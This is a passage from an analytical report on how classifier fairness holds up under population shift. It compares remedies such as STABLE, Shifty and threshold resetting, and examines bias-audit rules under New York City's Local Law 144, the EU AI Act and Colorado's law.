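The limits from the worst-case audits on the HELOC credit data could not be this tight because they had to hold for every nearby population. Taturyan and colleagues make a similar comparison. If two groups are equally large in the training data, a ball of distributions that includes every mix from 10% to 90% must have a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.37. A ball of that size also contains many populations whose features or outcomes have changed in ways unrelated to the mix. STABLE excludes those populations, so its limits are tighter but apply to far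 fewer populations.

The guarantee also protects less against fairness flips than the word "deployment" suggests. For any classifier, a change in the mix of groups affects only the overall rate, not the gap between the groups. If a classifier selects 30% of both groups and the target is 20%, it has no demographic parity gap, but its "deployment gap", the largest distance between the overall rate and the target, is ten points. A university with a fixed number of places may care about that distance, but it does not measure whether women and men have the same chance of admission.

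On Adult and COMPAS, STABLE had by far the smallest deployment gap in every comparison. This is unsurprising, because the other methods did not aim for the target, and the researchers chose some of STABLE's settings to make this gap small on validation data. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy allows a more even comparison, and those results were mixed. On COMPAS, STABLE did better than a method that adds a fairness constraint during training and another that adjusts the predictions afterwards. On Adult, all methods were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy when the goal was equal opportunity, but STABLE lost more accuracy than the others when the goal was a small demographic parity gap.

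Taturyan and colleagues also trained classifiers on California's records for the census income task and tested them in 11 other states. STABLE's overall selection rate stayed closest to the target in every state, and its accuracy was generally similar to or higher than that of the other methods. The two rival methods' overall rates tended to fall as the share of White residents rose. STABLE's rate also varied somewhat, because the states differ in more than their racial mix. It is unclear why a classifier that predicts high incomes should select the same share of people in every state, when the real share of high earners varies.

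Shifty, one of the methods compared, failed to return a solution in up to five of ten runs at a given tolerance on Adult and COMPAS, but in only one of 60 runs on the census data. Taturyan and colleagues discarded these runs, so Shifty's averages cover only the runs that produced a classifier. For demographic parity, a typical successful Shifty run took about three minutes on Adult, compared with ten seconds for STABLE. On the census data Shifty was faster, taking 39 seconds compared with about four minutes for STABLE.

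### Resetting thresholds after deployment

Asiaee and Aryan offer a correction for prevalence shifts, which leave equal opportunity intact but usually break demographic parity. According to their theorem, parity survives only if the changes in prevalence satisfy:

change in π_A / change in π_B = (TPR_B − FPR_B) / (TPR_A − FPR_A)

This is the condition for both groups' selection rates to change by the same amount. For the hiring tool in the first example, TPR − FPR is 0.49 for women and 0.48 for men. If prevalence fell by four points among men, it would have to fall by 3.9 points among women to leave the gap in selection rates unchanged.

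Asiaee and Aryan also say that demographic parity holds when both groups' prevalences change by the same proportion, but this does not follow from their theorem. Suppose prevalence rises by a tenth in each group, from 40% to 44% in one and from 20% to 22% in the other. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, the selection rates rise by 2.4 points and 1 point, so if they were equal before, they no longer are.

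Their correction, called TAP-GPPS, has three stages:

1. Estimate each group's new prevalence from the new people's features, without their outcomes.
2. Adjust each person's predicted probability for the change in prevalence.
3. Choose a threshold for each group so that the selection rates are equal.

One way to carry out the first stage is to solve the earlier identity for prevalence, using error rates measured on the source data:

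new prevalence = (new selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the women in the hiring tool's second year, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.31 − 0.133) / (0.625 − 0.133), or 36%. This is correct if only prevalence changed, and the employer did not have to wait to see how anyone performed. However, with 500 women the standard error of the estimate is 4.2 points, even if the error rates are known exactly, so the employer could not tell whether prevalence had fallen from 40% or stayed the same.

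Another way to estimate the new prevalence is to start with the old one, adjust everyone's probability accordingly, average the results to get a new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. The adjustment, which also serves as the second stage, multiplies a person's odds of a positive outcome by the new odds for their group divided by the old odds. When prevalence falls from 40% to 36%, the factor is (0.36/0.64) / (0.40/0.60), or 0.84. For a woman whose predicted chance of doing well was 50%, the new prediction is 46%.

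The third stage can undo the advantage of an equal opportunity classifier. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores for positives and negatives, two groups start with a prevalence of 40% and a threshold of 0, and prevalence then rises to 50% in one of them. The table shows that group's rates, and its gaps from the unchanged group, before and after a higher threshold restores demographic parity.

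| | Selection rate | True positive rate | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift, threshold 0 | 43.2% | 84.1% | 0 | 0 |
| After the shift, threshold 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 6.8 | 0 |
| After the shift, threshold 0.28 | 43.2% | 76.4% | 0 | 7.8 |

Actual positives in the group are now less likely to get a yes than actual positives in the other group, because positives have become more common in their group. Lowering the other group's threshold instead would also restore demographic parity, but it would open an equal opportunity gap of nearly six points. The higher threshold reduces accuracy in the group only slightly, from 84.1% to 83.2%. Asiaee and Aryan report that their method achieved demographic parity on synthetic and semi-synthetic data with minimal loss of utility, but the example shows that a small loss of accuracy can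 come with a large new gap in true positive rates.

An employer could restore demographic parity without estimating prevalence by ranking this year's female and male applicants separately by score and selecting, say, the top 40% of each. Prevalence estimates help the employer choose which of the many pairs of thresholds with equal selection rates would lead to the fewest mistakes. If the thresholds are based on the new applicants' actual scores, a wrong assumption about the shift would therefore reduce accuracy, but the selection rates would still match.

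Separate thresholds for each group may be open to legal challenge. Giguere and colleagues note that some laws prohibit using race or sex in hiring decisions, and a threshold that differs by sex does this. Asiaee and Aryan cite legal requirements around demographic parity as one reason someone might need their method. An employer could therefore be under pressure to equalise selection rates but barred from the most direct way of doing so. STABLE avoids this problem because it uses group membership only in training. Shifty can avoid it too, since its fairness test needs each person's group but the classifier does not.

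### When several things change at once

The main objection to these remedies is that each assumes a particular type of shift. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge that Shifty's guarantees may fail if people within a group also change, or if the new proportions fall outside the range the user gave. A study of medical models suggests that this worry is realistic.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states and measured accuracy as how often the correct condition was among its top three guesses. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

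This is a gap in accuracy, not in demographic parity or equal opportunity. Chance probably doesn't explain the increase. If the two age groups with the largest difference had 300 Colombian cases each and the model was right about 80% of the time, the standard error of that difference would be 3.3 percentage points.

To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram in which age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the cases so that its causes had the same distribution in both countries, then tested whether the variable's average still differed.

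The reweighting is needed because a difference in raw averages can be misleading. Suppose that in both countries a condition accounts for 5% of cases among younger patients and 15% among older ones. If 40% of the US patients and 50% of the Colombian patients are older, the condition accounts for 9% of US cases and 10% of Colombian ones. Reweighting both sets of cases to the same age mix removes the difference, which shows that only the age mix differs between the countries.

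In the real data, differences remained at every step. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 in the US, although the mix of sexes was similar. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the frequency of three of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed significantly. After they also adjusted for diagnosis, the photographs differed. For example, among women aged 65 and over with one particular diagnosis, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US, although this comparison involved only 18 Colombian cases.

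Schrouff and colleagues call such a mixture a compound shift. They suggest that one change can cause several of these differences at once. For instance, a new camera may produce different images and also reach some groups of patients before others.

The Colombian data violate the assumptions of every remedy. Shifty and STABLE allow for an older population, but assume that people of a given age have the same conditions as before. Asiaee and Aryan allow both the mix of groups and the prevalence in each group to change, but assume that patients with a given condition produce the same kind of photographs. The researchers found a similar failure within one hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units, and its fairness did not transfer to patients from cardiac units.

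The dermatology tests compare averages, so they can miss a change in spread, and they depend on the diagram of causes being roughly right. They also identify which parts of the data changed but not how much each change contributed to the 12.86-point gap, so the older population may account for very little of it.

Moving STABLE from California to 11 other states partly tests how well one of these remedies works under a compound shift. Its overall selection rate stayed fairly close to the target, but that doesn't show whether the gap between groups stayed small. The other census experiments give better evidence on gaps. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn's method, which guards against any sufficiently small change instead of one particular type, kept the average equal opportunity gap across the states smaller than earlier methods did, though the gap was still wider than in California.

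An organisation could use the tests from the dermatology study to choose a remedy, but it would first need a sample of people from the new population with known outcomes. It could also use that sample to measure the equal opportunity gap directly, so the tests would mainly help it decide what to do about the gap. If only the age mix had changed, reweighting the old training data to match the new ages might be enough. If the photographs had changed as well, the model would probably need training on new ones.

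## What bias audit laws require to be tested

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias before using them, and again every year. The law requires figures on how a tool treated past applicants or handled test data, but it does not require employers to test how the tool would treat a different set of people. The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's law on automated decisions are broader, but neither clearly requires such a test.

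### What Local Law 144 covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules for applying it. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies if an employer relies only on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a tool's score as one of several equal factors therefore doesn't need an audit.

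The employer is responsible for the audit, even if a vendor built the tool. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped build, sell or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. An employer can't use a tool if its last audit is more than a year old.

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. They can pool records from several employers, and an employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, says the department has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data. Employers can limit the historical data to one region or period, though the audit should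 explain why.

The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but the auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Employers must publish these ratios along with the selection rates, the number of applicants in each category and the number whose category is unknown. The audit does not use true outcomes, so it cannot measure equal opportunity.

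The law sets no pass mark and, according to DCWP's guide, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

For tools that give scores, the city's rule instead compares the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide the effect of a mean shift. In the earlier example with normal scores, lowering group B's average by 0.10 reduced the ratio of actual selection rates from 0.82 to 0.71. If the groups are equally large, the published ratio would fall only from 0.89 to 0.82. If everyone's score fell by the same amount, the published ratio would not change, because the median would fall too.

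### A tool that falls below 0.8 between audits

DCWP's rule includes a sample audit in which a tool selects 215 of 412 White men, the most selected category, and 95 of 226 Black men. The ratio of Black men's selection rate to White men's is 0.806. Suppose an employer publishes these figures in January 2026 for its 2025 applicants.

In 2026 the same numbers of people apply, but the average score among Black men is 0.05 standard deviations lower. If scores are normally distributed, the tool selects about 91 Black men instead of 95, and the ratio falls to 0.77. Even selecting 94 would have given a ratio of 0.797. The ratio for Black applicants of both sexes is still 0.82, so only the categories that combine race and sex show the change.

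Under Local Law 144, the employer can keep using the tool and showing 0.806 on its website until January 2027 without recalculating anything. The next audit might not reveal the change. If the auditor pools the employer's new records with those of nine other employers where the tool still selects 95 of 226 Black men, the published ratio is 0.802.

As with the hiring tool in the first example, a drop this small could easily be due to chance.

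### Compliance and enforcement

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that their tools fall outside the law, so the low number does not prove widespread violation. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), is named after this problem.

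In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit may contain 20 or 30 ratios, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to place it among the 53%.

The audits are a poor record of how fairness changes over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. Some organisations replaced the old report at the same web address. There was little evidence of whether a vendor had altered a tool between audits, so a reader usually couldn't distinguish a fairness flip from the effect of new software. Audits that used test data could be even less informative. In at least one, the applicants' scores were random numbers.

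The New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective" in a review summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote.

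That may change, as DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

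### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

Black, Gillis and Hall explain in *D-Hacking* (2024) how a disparate impact case works in US courts. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is a business necessity, but it still loses if a less discriminatory practice would achieve the same goal. Courts treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for the size of the disparity. They also want evidence that the disparity is not due to chance, though the Supreme Court has declined to say how many standard deviations are enough.

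Federal policy has turned against such cases. In April 2025, President Trump used Executive Order 14281 to tell agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the federal government argued in a June 2026 memo that this enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination. The EEOC is also expected to withdraw the 1978 guidelines.

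These steps don't repeal Title VII, which has explicitly covered disparate impact since 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. Local Law 144 would also still apply without the guidelines, because DCWP's rule cites them but contains its own definition of the ratio.

### The European Union and Colorado

The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists systems for employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk systems. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

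Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, matter most here. Article 10 requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine them for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to stay so throughout their life. Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing performance data after they sell a system. The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a pass mark, so two providers could test for different things and both claim to comply.

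Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement drops that duty (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026) and annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

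The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must describe a system's training data and known limitations, and give instructions for monitoring it. Organisations that use the system must tell people about it, explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Enforcement could start later. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended it until 14 days after a ruling on the AI company xAI's request to block the law.

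Developers must also report "material updates", but the law defines these as changes to the system, such as new software or settings, so a shift in feature means that makes a classifier unfair would not count.

### The argument for robust testing

Black and colleagues argue that rules like these allow "d-hacking", or discrimination hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. A company can likewise train many models, or test one model on many samples, and report the result that looks fairest, whether deliberately or by accident.

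Researchers trained four types of model with a fairness method and measured the demographic parity gap between men and women. They repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage applications from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of any other model. On its best split the gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company that reported only that split could present the model with the largest average gap as the fairest.

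Their other experiment tested models in the area where they were trained and then in another. The mortgage models were trained in Suffolk County, which includes the city of Boston, and then also tested in a more rural part of greater Boston. The income models were trained on census data from California and then also tested in Tennessee. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Suffolk County | More rural area | California | Tennessee |
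|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

Every gap widened, and the fairest model in the original area was not the fairest in the new one. But the mortgage results are noisy. The accuracy figures for Suffolk County exactly fit a test set of 127 people, or a multiple of 127. If the test set had 127 people, half of them women, and the models approved about 90% of applicants, the standard error of each gap would be 5.3 percentage points. Chance could then explain the random forest's increase, but not logistic regression's 22-point increase.

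Courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not an accident of the sample. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard. They reviewed US policy and found that official documents required robustness for accuracy and safety but hardly mentioned it for fairness. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the documents they hoped to improve, Executive Order 14110 on AI.

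They recommend that companies report confidence intervals for fairness measures, register their tests in advance, and give customers a simple way to check fairness on their own data. They also suggest that regulators run stress tests on hypothetical populations that the companies have not seen.

Confidence intervals seem the easiest of these to justify. In DCWP's sample audit, the 95% interval around the ratio of 0.806 runs from about 0.67 to 0.96. Publishing it would take almost no extra work and would show readers how little the audit can establish.

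### Objections to mandatory tests under shift

Black and colleagues accept that robust testing would take significant investment. For many employers, the number of applicants is a tighter limit than money. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, detecting a 2.7-point change in the gap took at least 3,600 people per group, but DCWP's sample audit has only 226 Black men. Stricter tests could also give employers another reason to claim that their tools fall outside the law.

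Missing data are a more basic problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer it. The city's sample audit includes 250 such people. If they were all Black men, the ratio for Black men would be 0.38 if the tool had rejected all of them and 1.39 if it had selected all of them.

Those extremes are very unlikely, but the problem remains under milder assumptions. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the real audits, and 70% of the lower bounds were below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. A forecast of how fairness would change in a new population is of little use if fairness in the present one is unknown. The EU has tried to make data on people's group membership easier to use. Orrick's *EU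 AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

People can also disagree about which shifts to test. The tool in the worked example passes if the test lowers Black men's average score by 0.005 standard deviations, and fails if the drop is 0.01. No law specifies which shift is reasonable. A company would have an incentive to choose the smaller one, while a regulator might test on a population that will never exist. Keeping the regulator's test data secret would prevent companies from choosing an easy test, but it would not make the test population realistic.

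Finally, sampling noise would cause many alarms, and harmless changes would cause others. A ratio can even fall because an employer did something useful. Suppose an outreach campaign attracts 50 more Black men, most with little experience, and the tool selects ten of them. It now selects 105 Black men instead of 95, but their selection rate drops from 42% to 38%, and the ratio falls to 0.73.

This is a good argument against automatically banning a tool when a ratio crosses a threshold, but a weaker one against measuring the ratio more often, because an employer can investigate a drop before deciding how to respond.

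### Existing duties that could cover shifts

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tests under shift. Article 10 requires data to reflect, as far as the system's purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used. A company that trained a hiring tool on French applicants and sold it in Poland would struggle to meet this requirement without checking how the tool treats Polish applicants. The article also requires providers to look for bias, so the check should arguably compare groups.

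Article 15 is less clear, because it requires consistent accuracy and robustness but does not mention consistent fairness. Monitoring under Article 72 could detect that a classifier had become unfair, but only after it had affected people. None of these articles will apply to hiring tools before December 2027.

In Colorado, a developer that knows its system becomes unfair when applicants are older or less experienced would probably have to disclose this as a known limitation. The law also requires notice when a system's limitations change. But these duties cover only what a developer knows, so a developer could avoid them by not testing.

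US lending rules include a duty to retest. Black and colleagues quote Federal Trade Commission guidance that lenders should base credit decisions on data that they "periodically" revalidate and adjust to maintain predictive ability. The wording covers only accuracy, though a lender could compare groups at the same time. The 1978 employment guidelines do cover fairness, and call for employers to check each job for adverse impact at least once a year. That provision would disappear if the EEOC withdrew the guidelines.

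An audit under Local Law 144 already measures the effects of real shifts whenever the auditor uses data from recent applicants. But the rule does not require recent data, or separate results for each employer in a pooled audit. DCWP could add both requirements without asking anyone to predict how the population will change.
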